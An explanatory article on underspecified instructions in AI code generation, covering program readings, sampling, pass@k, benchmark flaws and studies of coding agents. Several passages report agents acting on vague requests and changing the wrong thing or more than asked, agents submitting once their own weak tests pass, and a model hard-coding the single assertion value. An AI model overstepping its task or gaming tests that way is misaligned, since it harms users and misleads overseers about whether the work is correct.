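# Ambiguous instructions in code generation, and the effect of grouping equivalent phrasings when choosing a program

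## What underspecified means, and how a code model answers an instruction

Code generation means producing a computer program from a description in ordinary language. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a great deal of it. A person types an instruction, such as "remove duplicates from a list", but the instruction often fits several programs that behave differently. The model typically returns one of them, the program runs without an error, and the person may discover only later that it doesn't do what they had in mind.

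One remedy is to draw several programs from the model and choose among them. Some methods choose by comparing the user's instruction with other instructions the user could have given, on the theory that people pick their words for a reason. This comparison goes wrong when many of the alternatives are the same request in different words. One fix is to group equivalent phrasings before making the comparison.

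### The readings of an instruction

The instruction "remove duplicates from a list" has more than one reading, where a reading is one program behaviour that a person could reasonably take the instruction to mean. Given the list `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, one programmer might keep the first copy of each number and return `[3, 1, 2]`. Another might remove every number that occurs more than once and return `[1, 2]`. A third might treat the result as a mathematical set and return the distinct values in sorted order, `[1, 2, 3]`. The third reading is looser than the other two, since the instruction doesn't mention sorting, but each program correctly implements its reading.

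Adding detail to an instruction rules out some readings but can leave others. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately rewrote programming tasks to make them ambiguous. Their version of one task from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, asks for a program that removes duplicate occurrences and keeps the remaining elements in their initial order. This wording rules out sorting but doesn't specify whether to keep one copy of a repeated number or none, so on `[1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]` one program returns `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` and another returns `[1, 3, 5]`.

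Yang and colleagues call an instruction ambiguous for code generation only when it has two plausible interpretations, I and I′, whose functions give different results on at least one input x, so that F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x). For instance, a request for the sorted distinct values leaves open which of two 3s to discard, but this does not make it ambiguous, because the output is the same either way.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, put the same idea in terms of sets. An underspecified description d admits a set of feasible programs {P₁, P₂, …}, one of which is P*, the program the user intends. Nobody can list the whole set for a real instruction, because what counts as feasible is a human judgement. The text narrows the possibilities to this set, but narrowing them further to P* depends on something other than the text.

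Instructions can leave behaviour open in several ways. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) borrow three definitions from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with stating what a program must do. A description is ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, incomplete if it doesn't define the response to some class of input or situation, and contradictory if some of its statements conflict. They illustrate all three by modifying a task that originally asks for the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version drops the word "triangular", the ambiguous version describes a three-sided form stretched across a distance, and the contradictory version asks for both code output and a textual formula.

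Contradictory instructions don't quite fit the idea of a set of readings, since no program satisfies the whole text taken literally. Richter and Papadakis treat each way of resolving the conflict as a separate reading, which seems sensible. The other two categories, ambiguity and incompleteness, overlap. "Remove duplicates from a list" is ambiguous about what counts as a duplicate and incomplete about the order of the result, and Yang and colleagues count missing detail as a type of ambiguity, which they call vagueness. "Underspecified" is the safer word for all of these, including contradictory instructions.

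### A probability for every program

A language model writes a program in small pieces called tokens: a word, part of a word, a bracket. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the instruction and all the tokens so far. The software draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole program c under an instruction i is therefore a product, as Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation*, write it out:

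P(c | i) = P(c₁ | i) × P(c₂ | i, c₁) × P(c₃ | i, c₁, c₂) × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answering "remove duplicates from a list" has just written `return`. It gives the next token `list` a probability of 0.6, `sorted` 0.3 and an opening bracket 0.1. The likely continuations are these:

- `return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, which keeps first occurrences
- `return sorted(set(xs))`, which gives the sorted distinct values
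- `return [x for x in xs if xs.count(x) == 1]`, which keeps what appears once

A single draw has more or less settled the reading, and every later token follows from it.

A setting called temperature (τ) controls how random the draw is. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that recover source code from compiled programs, describes its effect. As τ approaches zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. A larger τ flattens the distribution and produces more varied output. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities above stay the same. At τ = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at τ = 2 roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Under greedy decoding, the user would get the first program every time.

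*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) defines a code model as a probability distribution over programs, given an instruction, and estimates that distribution by sampling N programs and counting how often each behaviour turns up. One example is an instruction to swap the case of all letters and replace all vowels, with no "and" or "then" between the two steps. DeepSeek-V3 performed both steps in sequence, as the user intended, in 10% of samples. In the other 90% it swapped the case of the consonants only.

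The programs produced by these repeated draws are called candidates. Ten is a common number, but it is small enough that the candidates can all miss the intended reading. If that reading has a probability of 0.1 per draw, all ten will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and no method of choosing among them can then recover it.

Many current models generate reasoning tokens before answering. OpenAI lists recovery from ambiguity among the benefits of this reasoning, but it does not show the tokens to developers who use its models through its programming interface. Users also can't always adjust the temperature. According to AWS's documentation for *Claude Fable 5*, an Anthropic model from June 2026, the model accepts a temperature of 1.0 or none at all, and its reasoning is always on. Anyone can still sample from such a model's distribution over programs. But the probability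 of a given program is now a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, which an outsider has no practical way to compute. Methods that need exact token probabilities are easier to run on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and Cao and colleagues use models of this kind.

### Equivalent instructions and equivalent programs

Jia and colleagues define two programs as equivalent if they produce identical outputs on all valid inputs, even if their code differs. For example, `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` is equivalent to a six-line loop that records each new number and skips later repeats.

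No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, so Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, check it on test data instead, as researchers in this area generally do. Richter and Papadakis are careful to call two programs "indistinguishable" with respect to a set of test inputs, which is the weaker and more honest claim. How much weaker depends on the inputs:

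| Reading | `[3, 1, 3, 2]` | `[1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]` | `[1, 2, 3]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep first occurrences | `[3, 1, 2]` | `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` | `[1, 2, 3]` |
| Keep what appears once | `[1, 2]` | `[1, 3, 5]` | `[1, 2, 3]` |
| Sorted distinct values | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` | `[1, 2, 3]` |

The first input separates all three readings. The second does not separate first occurrences from sorted distinct values, because the list is already in order, and the third separates none of the readings. A program cluster is a group of candidates that give the same outputs on the same test inputs. A poor set of inputs will put programs that follow different readings into the same cluster.

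Equivalence between instructions is a different relation. Two instructions are equivalent if they describe the same behaviour or, where they are underspecified, if they allow the same readings. Cao and colleagues give "return the sum of a list of integers" and "compute the total of all integers in a list" as an equivalent pair; changing "sum" to "product" would break the equivalence. Instructions can't be run, so their equivalence has to be judged from the meaning of the words, and Cao and colleagues use a language model to do this. An instruction cluster is a group of instructions judged equivalent in this way.

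Small edits can fall on either side of the line. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, start from a task that asks for a given number to go between every two consecutive elements of a list. One of their variants changes nearly all the vocabulary, putting a "filler" between "neighboring entries", and still asks for the same thing. Another keeps most of the original words but says only to insert the number into the list, without saying where. By the look of the text the second variant is much closer to the original, yet it is the one that has lost a requirement. (Both variants keep the worked example, in which `[1, 2, 3]` and 4 give `[1, 4, 2, 4, 3]`, so an attentive reader could still recover the missing rule.)

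Equivalence between instructions is easy to confuse with equivalence between programs, but neither implies the other. A single instruction, such as "remove duplicates", can yield candidates in three different program clusters. The same model can also write different programs for two equivalent instructions. Paul and colleagues measure this sensitivity as how far a task description can move from its original wording before the model's program starts to fail. They tested four older models, including Codex and Falcon 7B, and found them less robust on more complex tasks. Conversely, instructions that aren't equivalent can lead to the same program. `sorted(set(xs))` is a reasonable answer both to "remove duplicates from a list" and to "return the distinct values in ascending order", though only the second instruction specifies the order.

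### Scoring a choice among ten candidates

Benchmarks for code generation call a program correct if it passes all the tests that come with the task. The standard measure built on this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. Drawing k programs once and looking would give a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, instead draw a larger number n, count the m correct ones, and compute

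pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

for each task, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of k from the n samples contains no correct program. If fewer than k of the samples are wrong, every handful contains a correct one and pass@k is 1. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks, and *Beyond pass@k* (2026) still uses the same estimator.

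Say a user wants the sorted distinct values, and ten candidates for "remove duplicates from a list" match the probabilities above: six keep first occurrences, three sort, and one keeps only values that appear once. Then n = 10 and m = 3. Pass@1 is 0.3, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Estimating pass@5 as 1 − 0.7⁵ gives about 0.83, which is too low. Chen and colleagues prove that this shortcut is biased.

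A pass@5 of 0.92 is not much use to someone who wants one program. As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of the k samples, and a user has no such oracle. The user cares about selection accuracy, the share of tasks on which the chosen candidate passes all the tests. Reranking methods are meant to raise selection accuracy by scoring the candidates and returning the highest-scoring one.

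To judge a selection accuracy one needs to know what was possible with those candidates. Here is the duplicates task again, as task A, with three others:

| Task | Correct candidates out of 10 | Random choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| B | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| C | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| D | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| Average | | 47.5% | 75% |

Headroom is the difference between the two averages, 27.5 percentage points here. It all comes from tasks A and D, because every method succeeds on B and fails on C. A reranker that succeeds on B and D but returns a keep-first program for A has a selection accuracy of 50%, only 2.5 points better than picking at random. Getting A right as well would raise its accuracy to 75%, the maximum, but a quarter of the users would still receive a wrong program.

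Headroom varies a great deal between models and benchmarks. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Cao and colleagues report it for pools of ten candidates. With the small model Llama-3-8B on HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with more tests, a random choice is right 34.3% of the time and the headroom is 32.9 points, so no reranker could exceed 67.2%. With the larger Llama-3-70B on BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, the headroom is only 8.7 points. A gain of three points would be about 9% of the headroom in the first setting and about 34% in the second.

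A comparison of selection methods is fair only if they all choose from the same candidates. Mächtle and colleagues therefore fix the pool before running any method, so that luck in sampling isn't mistaken for good selection. The size of the pool also matters, because extra samples can raise the perfect chooser's score while leaving random choice's score about the same. In their decompilation experiments, the perfect chooser's score climbed steeply over the first 20 or so candidates and levelled off between 60 and 80. Random choice serves as the baseline, but a method can score below it. Chen and colleagues found that picking the program with the highest total log probability can do slightly worse than picking at random.

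## How an unclear instruction produces a plausible wrong program

A code model tends to go wrong on an unclear instruction in four ways: it takes the most probable reading, fills a gap with a common default, drops a condition the instruction stated, or ignores an example that shows which reading is correct. These errors overlap, and one program can combine several.

### From instruction to mismatch

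Sometimes the most probable reading of an instruction is not the one the user had in mind. Yang and colleagues give the instruction "Given a positive integer n, return the product of the digits". Almost anyone would multiply all the digits, so that 3526 gives 180, but the intended program multiplies only the odd digits, giving 3 × 5 = 15. No model could infer this from the instruction, and a human programmer would make the same mistake. In other cases, the possible readings are closer in probability. In a request to keep the strings that contain a given "pattern", the word could mean literal text or a regular expression, a notation in which some characters have special meanings. If the pattern is `a.c`, a literal search skips the string `abc`, while a regular expression matches it because the dot stands for any character.

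When an instruction leaves out a detail, the model has to supply it. After Larbi and colleagues deleted the word "triangular" from a request for a prism's volume, the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. This design is reasonable, but useless to someone who knows only the triangle's dimensions. A pyramid task that Jia and colleagues discuss gives a "height" without specifying whether it is the vertical height or the slant height, which is measured up the middle of a sloping face. For a square base of side 3 and a height of 4, the surface area is 33 using the slant reading and about 34.6 using the vertical reading, close enough that a wrong answer looks believable.

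A model can also ignore part of the instruction. In Larbi and colleagues' ambiguous version of the prism task, the program calculated the area of a triangle and did not use the distance the shape was "stretched". In the task that swaps cases and replaces vowels, most programs from DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, ignored the word "all" in "all letters", even though the prompt included an example of the correct result.

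### Twenty programs that failed the same example

In another of Jia and colleagues' tasks, a model completely disregarded an example in its prompt. The input is a list of connections between the nodes of a graph, and the instruction is to delete the "repeating" ones. As with "remove duplicates from a list", this could mean deleting every copy or only the extra ones, so A–B, B–C, A–B could become either B–C alone or A–B and B–C. This prompt, however, included a worked example whose output fits only the first reading, in which every copy is deleted.

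Jia and colleagues sampled 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3. All 20 kept the first copy of each repeated connection and so failed the example in the prompt, which left no correct program to choose.

DeepSeek-V3 consistently wrote the intended program when the instruction included the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", so the task itself wasn't too hard for it. The word "repeating" probably biased the model strongly towards keeping one copy of everything because code that does this is far more common than code that discards all copies. Jia and colleagues say more generally that current models have trouble working out what an example implies when the text beside it is ambiguous. They chose this task as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

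Running any of the 20 programs on the example would have exposed the error, but a model that only writes code doesn't run it. Even a failed run may not be enough for the model to correct the program. On the pyramid task, every sampled program used the wrong height and failed the example. Jia and colleagues then tried μFix, a method in which the model revises its analysis of the task after its program fails. The model attributed the small numerical difference to rounding and did not change its interpretation of "height". None of the resulting programs passed the tests.

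### Making clear tasks unclear

Researchers measure how much an unclear instruction lowers a model's accuracy by rewording benchmark tasks to make them less clear, then running the original tests on the programs the model writes.

Larbi and colleagues used GPT-4 to write an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each task in HumanEval and in MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems for beginners. They gave it a definition of each flaw, some guidelines and an example. In their example of incompleteness, a request to sort a list of integers in ascending order becomes a request for "a sorted version" of a list. Five researchers read all the altered tasks, rated 85% as natural and found the intended flaw in 93%. The team edited the rest by hand until the reviewers accepted everything.

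Seven models then each generated one program for each version, using greedy decoding. The table gives HumanEval results for three of them. The first number is the percentage of programs that passed the tests, and the second is the percentage that ran without an error but gave a wrong result.

| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8 / 24.4 | 45.1 / 53.7 | 34.8 / 64.6 | 6.7 / 89 |
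| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0 / 11.0 | 61.1 / 31.1 | 56.1 / 38.4 | 8.5 / 73.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 37.8 / 45.7 | 25.0 / 59.8 | 24.4 / 55.5 | 4.3 / 61.0 |

On the ambiguous tasks, 99% of GPT-4's programs ran without crashing, but about two thirds of those were wrong, so a user who checks only that a program runs learns very little about whether it is correct. Results on MBPP were similar, except that missing information lowered scores about as much as ambiguity did. Larger models usually started with higher scores, but their scores didn't reliably fall less.

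The results for contradictory instructions are hard to interpret because the tests still expect the answer to the original task. One altered task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, "but only include elements not in both". Another asks for the length of a string, returned as a string instead of a number. A model that follows the added phrase fails, so GPT-4's score of 6.7% mostly reflects the mismatch between the new instructions and the old tests.

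The other two kinds of rewriting often removed information as well as clarity. The original HumanEval task on greatest common divisors supplies the function's name, the types of its two inputs and two worked examples. The ambiguous version asks for the biggest whole number that divides exactly into "two given amounts" and omits all of these. Of the 3,114 error messages that Larbi and colleagues sorted by type, 2,573 were type errors, which Python raises when, for instance, a function receives the wrong number of arguments. Such errors would be expected if many of the altered tasks no longer specified the inputs. Another possible cause, according to Larbi and colleagues, is that models remember the original tasks from their training data and lose that advantage after any rewording.

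Yang and colleagues controlled the rewriting more tightly. They had DeepSeek-V3 write four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 tasks from HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. The ambiguity lay in a single word, the grammar, the meaning of a phrase, or a missing detail. Human reviewers spent more than 246 hours checking all four versions of 328 of the tasks, and accepted a version only if the original behaviour remained a plausible reading. Six models then wrote five programs for every version.

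Pass@1 fell by 7.2 points on average, but GPT-4 accounts for a large part of this. Without it, the published figures average out to a fall of about 4.2 points. On the BigCodeBench tasks, GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points under every kind of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10 under any. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a strong model can be unstable when the wording is unclear. But a loss that large and uniform, on only one benchmark, could also come from an error in running that part of the experiment. The HumanEval results look less odd, and in them missing detail lowered scores more than any other kind of ambiguity for five of the six models.

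Both studies tested GPT-4 on HumanEval, where it scored 73.8% in one and 72.7% in the other on the original tasks. Its score fell by 39 points on Larbi and colleagues' ambiguous versions, and by between 4 and 13 on Yang and colleagues'. The tests and sampling differed somewhat, but differences in how the tasks were rewritten probably explain most of the gap. An ambiguous phrase lowers the score moderately when the rest of the prompt is intact, and much more when the function's name, input types and examples are also removed.

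Models are also poor at noticing when an instruction is unclear. Larbi and colleagues showed each model 300 clear tasks and 300 altered ones and asked which were which. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.47. In Yang and colleagues' version of this test, Claude 3.5 flagged at least 94% of the ambiguous instructions, but about half of everything it flagged was clear. Each ambiguous instruction had one clear counterpart, so flagging every instruction would have worked about as well.

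### When a vaguer prompt gives a better program

Akli and colleagues dispute the idea, suggested by these results, that more detail is always better. They compared HumanEval with LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. A HumanEval task is usually a few lines long, while a LiveCodeBench problem has a full description, input limits, input and output formats, and several worked examples. They used GPT-5-mini to alter the tasks in three ways: replacing precise words with vaguer ones, deleting a single requirement, or adding typing and formatting errors. Ten models then wrote one program for each version.

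| Alteration | Average change on HumanEval | Average change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement deleted | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Vaguer words | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 points | −0.4 points |

The average changes on LiveCodeBench are small, but many individual results changed. When a requirement was missing, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 69 problems it had previously solved and solved 54 it had previously failed. On HumanEval, it lost 19 and gained 3.

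One of the gains came on a problem in which a traveller must visit every city in a road network by the shortest route. The network has no loops, so the traveller covers the roads on the longest path once and every other road twice. The right answer is therefore twice the total length of the roads minus the length of that path. With the full prompt, the model wrote a program that subtracted the longest single road instead. In the prompt's own example, the roads add up to 9, the longest path is 7 and the longest road is 4, so the program returned 14 instead of 11. After the researchers deleted a line that limited each road's length to a billion, the model's program subtracted the longest path and passed.

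Akli and colleagues think the deleted line, together with a note in the prompt about very large numbers, had steered the model towards a memorised shortcut that didn't fit. They read through all 54 of Claude Sonnet 4's gains and attribute 35% to a limit that suggested the wrong algorithm. In another 39%, the algorithm was already right, but a line in the prompt had led the model to read the input in the wrong format. Vaguer words could help for similar reasons. In a problem about exchanging the currencies of several countries, a model worked backwards through the exchanges and got the wrong total, but it worked forwards and got the right total when "currency" was changed to "resource".

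The vaguer versions also replaced the names of functions and their inputs, and this lowered scores too. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost 3.1 points on HumanEval when only the description changed, and another 9.1 when the names changed as well. Claude Sonnet 4 lost nothing from the new description but 7.3 points from the new names. Akli and colleagues suspect that models use a familiar name to retrieve a familiar solution. But a good name is also part of the instruction, since someone who reads `greatest_common_divisor` hardly needs the description.

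Vagueness itself may explain only part of the improvement. Akli and colleagues point to 47 cases in which at least two models went from failing to passing and none went the other way, but with ten models and 1,055 problems, many such agreements will occur by chance. If each model's gains from vaguer wording had fallen on problems at random, nearly 60 problems would have improved for two or more models. The actual number was 69, before excluding those that got worse for another model. For deleted requirements, chance would give about 30, and the actual number was 27.

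The typing errors are a useful comparison because they remove no information. Based on the study's totals, they turned a failure into a pass 296 times on LiveCodeBench, while deleting a requirement did so 294 times. Almost any change to a long prompt seems to change which borderline problems a model solves. Some of the explanations based on misleading words may well be right, though Akli and colleagues acknowledge that their study generates hypotheses and doesn't confirm them. But these results don't justify making an instruction vaguer in the hope of getting better code.

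### Why worked examples can make up for vague text

The same study suggests that deleting requirements did so little harm on LiveCodeBench because the prompts contain the same information in several places. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The altered version omits the words "distinct positive" and, taken literally, has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum as low as one likes. But the prompt still includes an example in which n is 5, k is 4 and the answer is 18, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6. A reader can recover both missing words from this example, since negative numbers would allow a smaller sum and so would repeated ones (five 1s add up to only 5).

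Akli and colleagues looked for signs that models do this by measuring attention, the weights that control how much a model draws on each part of the prompt as it writes. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the attention was on the description, so the model has little else to rely on when the description is damaged. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% was on the format specifications and the examples, which the alterations had not changed.

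This is a sensible account, but the evidence for it is indirect. High attention to an example doesn't prove that the example determined the program. Nearly all HumanEval tasks contain examples too, and the experiment never removed the examples alone. LiveCodeBench is also much harder, so weak models' scores start low and can't fall far. CodeLlama-7B solved 8.1% of the original problems, so a fall of 11.8 points was impossible. GPT-5-mini solved 52.5%, and deleting a requirement lowered its score by 4 points, or about 8% of its successes, compared with 10% on HumanEval. The richer prompts therefore gave only slight protection to the model with the highest score.

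An example probably helps most when the text doesn't strongly favor one reading. In the task about repeating connections, the wording had such a strong default reading that the example made no difference to any of the 20 programs. Even then, a user can test the program on the example, since that check doesn't depend on how the model read the text.

### Coding agents and vague requests

A coding agent is a model that can search a project's files, edit them and run code. It can often ask the user questions too, so in principle it has ways to resolve an unclear instruction that a model writing a single function lacks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether agents use them. GPT-4o shortened 500 reports of bugs and missing features from real Python projects, removing most of the code snippets and error messages. Six models worked from the full reports, from the shortened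 ones, and from the shortened ones with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full report.

Every model solved more problems when it had to ask questions, with improvements of up to 74% over working from the short report alone. When not told to ask, the models almost never did. In a separate test where the prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still asked nothing about 44% of the short reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when the prompt described questions as critical to success. The benefit of asking may be smaller in practice, because the simulated user was cooperative and knew which files needed changing. The short reports also had less detail than most of the vague reports people write.

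All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, but the 2026 studies of agents suggest that the habit has persisted. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode routine software maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a project or undoing a release. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 jobs. Some named the exact object to change, while others used phrases like "the old one" that could refer to several objects. The agents could reply with a question or run commands without approval. In 56% to 68% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or changed more than the job required. Vague descriptions greatly increased the errors, and hints that a mistake would affect other people or be hard to undo barely made the agents more cautious.

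Some newer models do ask good questions. In *ClarEval* (2026), when asked to "organize" a list, GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting it, while weaker models asked less useful questions or made unsafe assumptions. Asking also helps on larger projects. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), Chen, Zhong and colleagues gave six models vague requests for games, small apps and websites, and found that a round of questions before coding led to better requirements and better software.

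An agent that doesn't ask for clarification might still catch its mistake by testing the finished program, but this is unreliable even when the instruction is clear. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with specifications that three families of models had checked against the hidden tests. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed an error. Models were right only 53% of the time when asked to judge whether finished code was correct. An ambiguous instruction makes self-checking even less reliable, because an agent that has misread the request tends to write tests that expect the wrong behaviour, and its program will pass them.

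## What HumanEval and MBPP measure when the instruction is unclear

Most experiments on unclear instructions use HumanEval or MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks from 2021. Each task pairs a description with one reference solution and some tests. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model can program, but a program that follows a reasonable reading other than the task writer's counts as wrong, just like a program with a bug.

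### What the model sees and what the tests check

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 tasks by hand. Each prompt contains a function's signature (its name and inputs) and a docstring (a description placed inside the function). The docstring usually includes a few example inputs and outputs. The model writes the rest of the function, which passes if it gives the right result on every test. Each task has 7.7 tests on average. Codex, their model, passed 28.8% of the tasks when it wrote one program per task.

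The examples can settle what the words leave open. One docstring asks for the sum of "the odd elements that are in even positions". Python counts positions from zero, while most people count from one. For the list `[5, 8, 7, 1]`, counting from zero gives 5 + 7 = 12 and counting from one gives 1. The docstring includes this list with 12 as the answer, so a careful reader can tell which is right. (Codex's programs for this task passed only about 17% of the time, though they may have failed for other reasons.)

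MBPP has shorter descriptions than HumanEval, and its writers were less experienced. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) explain that Google recruited crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python, each of whom supplied a description, a reference solution and three tests. The workers could use the internet, and their descriptions were supposed to be concrete enough for a person to write the code without asking questions. Most of the 974 descriptions are one sentence long.

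The tests in MBPP are assertions, lines of code that state the correct output for a given input. The original prompt includes all three of a task's assertions, and the benchmark uses the same three to grade the program. They show the function's name and the form of the answer, and sometimes they rule out a reading of the instruction. Austin and colleagues measured how much this helps by giving their largest model 80 attempts at each task. It solved 43.2% of the tasks when the prompt gave the function's name but no assertions, 55.2% with one assertion and 58.4% with all three. The first assertion accounts for most of the gain, probably because its main use is to show the format of the inputs and outputs, which a second would only repeat.

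A model can also exploit assertions it has seen. One task is to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). The only Woodall number in the assertions is 383, and the model wrote a function that returns "true" for 383 and "false" for everything else. Austin and colleagues consider such cases rare. Still, *MultiPL-E* (2022), which translates HumanEval and MBPP into other programming languages, removes the assertions from the MBPP prompts and keeps them as hidden tests. The prompts in Hugging Face's *Eval* dataset show one assertion per task. The same MBPP task can therefore come with three examples, one or none, and two studies that both report an "MBPP score" may have used instructions that differ considerably in clarity.

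Three tests are also too few to catch many errors. MBPP's task 11 clearly asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. None of the strings in its tests contains the character more than twice, so a program that deletes every occurrence passes. All of the model's passing programs did this. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 tasks to see how common the problem was. The model solved 33 of the 50 under the original tests but only 29 under the harder ones, so roughly one in eight of its successes was false.

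### What Google's researchers found when they checked the tasks

Austin and colleagues noticed several kinds of flaws in the MBPP tasks. Some functions took odd inputs, such as a list together with its length. Others did something unexpected, such as converting a decimal to a whole number before returning it. Some descriptions lacked detail or had more than one reading. For example, one task is to find "the number of squares in a rectangle". In a grid two cells high and three wide, the answer is 6 if only single cells count and 8 if the two larger squares also count.

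The researchers edited some tasks and discarded others, which left a hand-verified set of 426. Each task had a conventional signature, tests that matched the description, and wording that they judged unambiguous to a human. They compared the original and edited versions of 100 tasks. The description changed in 56 of these, the tests in 30, and at least one of the two in 71. Their largest model solved 63 of the original versions and 79 of the edited ones, and two smaller models improved by 10 and 13 points.

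Clearer wording explains part of this improvement. In 15 of the tasks where the editing seemed to affect a model's success, only the description had changed, and 11 of the new descriptions were more detailed. One now specified that the function should flatten a list (merge the lists inside it into one) before adding up the numbers. Other edits made the tests less strict. For a function that returns unique values in no particular order, the original test would have failed a correct program for returning `[2, 1, 3]` instead of `[1, 2, 3]`, while the new test ignored the order. Random variation also played a part, since results differed on nine other tasks that were unchanged.

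### When a failed test means an untold requirement

A program can fail a test even when the instruction is clear. MBPP's task 57 asks for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, and gives 321 as the answer for `[1, 2, 3]`. Austin and colleagues' model instead returned the largest digit in the list, which would be 3. They think it confused the task with a similar one that is far more common online. Nothing in the instruction justifies that answer, so it was correct to count the program as a failure.

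MBPP's task 294 is different. It asks for the maximum value in a "heterogeneous" list, one that mixes integers, decimals and strings of text. Richter and Papadakis found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal. The tests require the largest integer. A third programmer might compare the strings and return whichever comes last alphabetically. Here is what each reading gives for two lists:

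| Reading | `['Python', 3, 2, 4, 5, 'version']` | `[3, 7.5, 'Python']` |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number | `5` | `7.5` |
| Largest integer | `5` | `3` |
| Last string alphabetically | `'version'` | `'Python'` |

Ignoring 7.5 is not the most natural way to find a maximum, but the task's history may explain it. The first list in the table comes from w3resource's *Python* exercises, a public collection that includes an almost identical problem. The sample solution ranks every integer above everything else in the list, which keeps strings from being chosen as the maximum. Its author probably wasn't thinking about decimals. The sample list has none, and the solution crashes on `[7.5, 'Python', 3]` because Python can't compare a decimal with a string. The exercise's function is called `max_val`, as is the function for task 294 in Hugging Face's *MultiPL E* dataset. If an MBPP contributor borrowed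 this exercise or one like it, the requirement to ignore decimals began as a side effect of a shortcut for excluding strings.

Programming skill would not help a model when the tests expect an unusual reading of "maximum". It could pass by guessing that reading or by having seen the solution before. The sensible response would be to ask what "maximum" means, but the benchmark gives no credit for asking.

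Richter and Papadakis name 11 other flawed MBPP tasks found by hand. They class tasks 102, 410 and 576 as ambiguous, like 294; tasks 7, 137, 244, 261 and 278 as incomplete; and tasks 459, 638 and 639 as contradictory. These are examples, so the total could be higher. At least two of them, 102 and 459, must have passed Google's check, because they also appear in MBPP+, a later version built from the hand-verified tasks. This isn't very surprising, because someone who reads a description next to its solution already knows the intended answer, which makes other readings hard to notice.

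### What stricter tests change

Researchers have usually responded to weak tests by adding more. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. Its system, EvalPlus, gives ChatGPT the reference solution to a task and prompts it to generate difficult inputs. EvalPlus then makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about a thousand more. It uses the reference solution's output as the correct output for each input.

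The new tests caught many real bugs. One HumanEval task asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that doesn't preserve order. The elements happened to come out in the right order on the original test inputs, so those tests missed the bug. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means it passed 20 fewer tasks.

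Liu and colleagues also found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, 10 of them in the basic logic. A function for checking dates lacks a pair of brackets and so rejects 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposed this mistake, but tests generated from that solution would have failed every correct program. The team rewrote all the reference solutions before using them, so it is now less likely, but still possible, that a program fails because the test is wrong.

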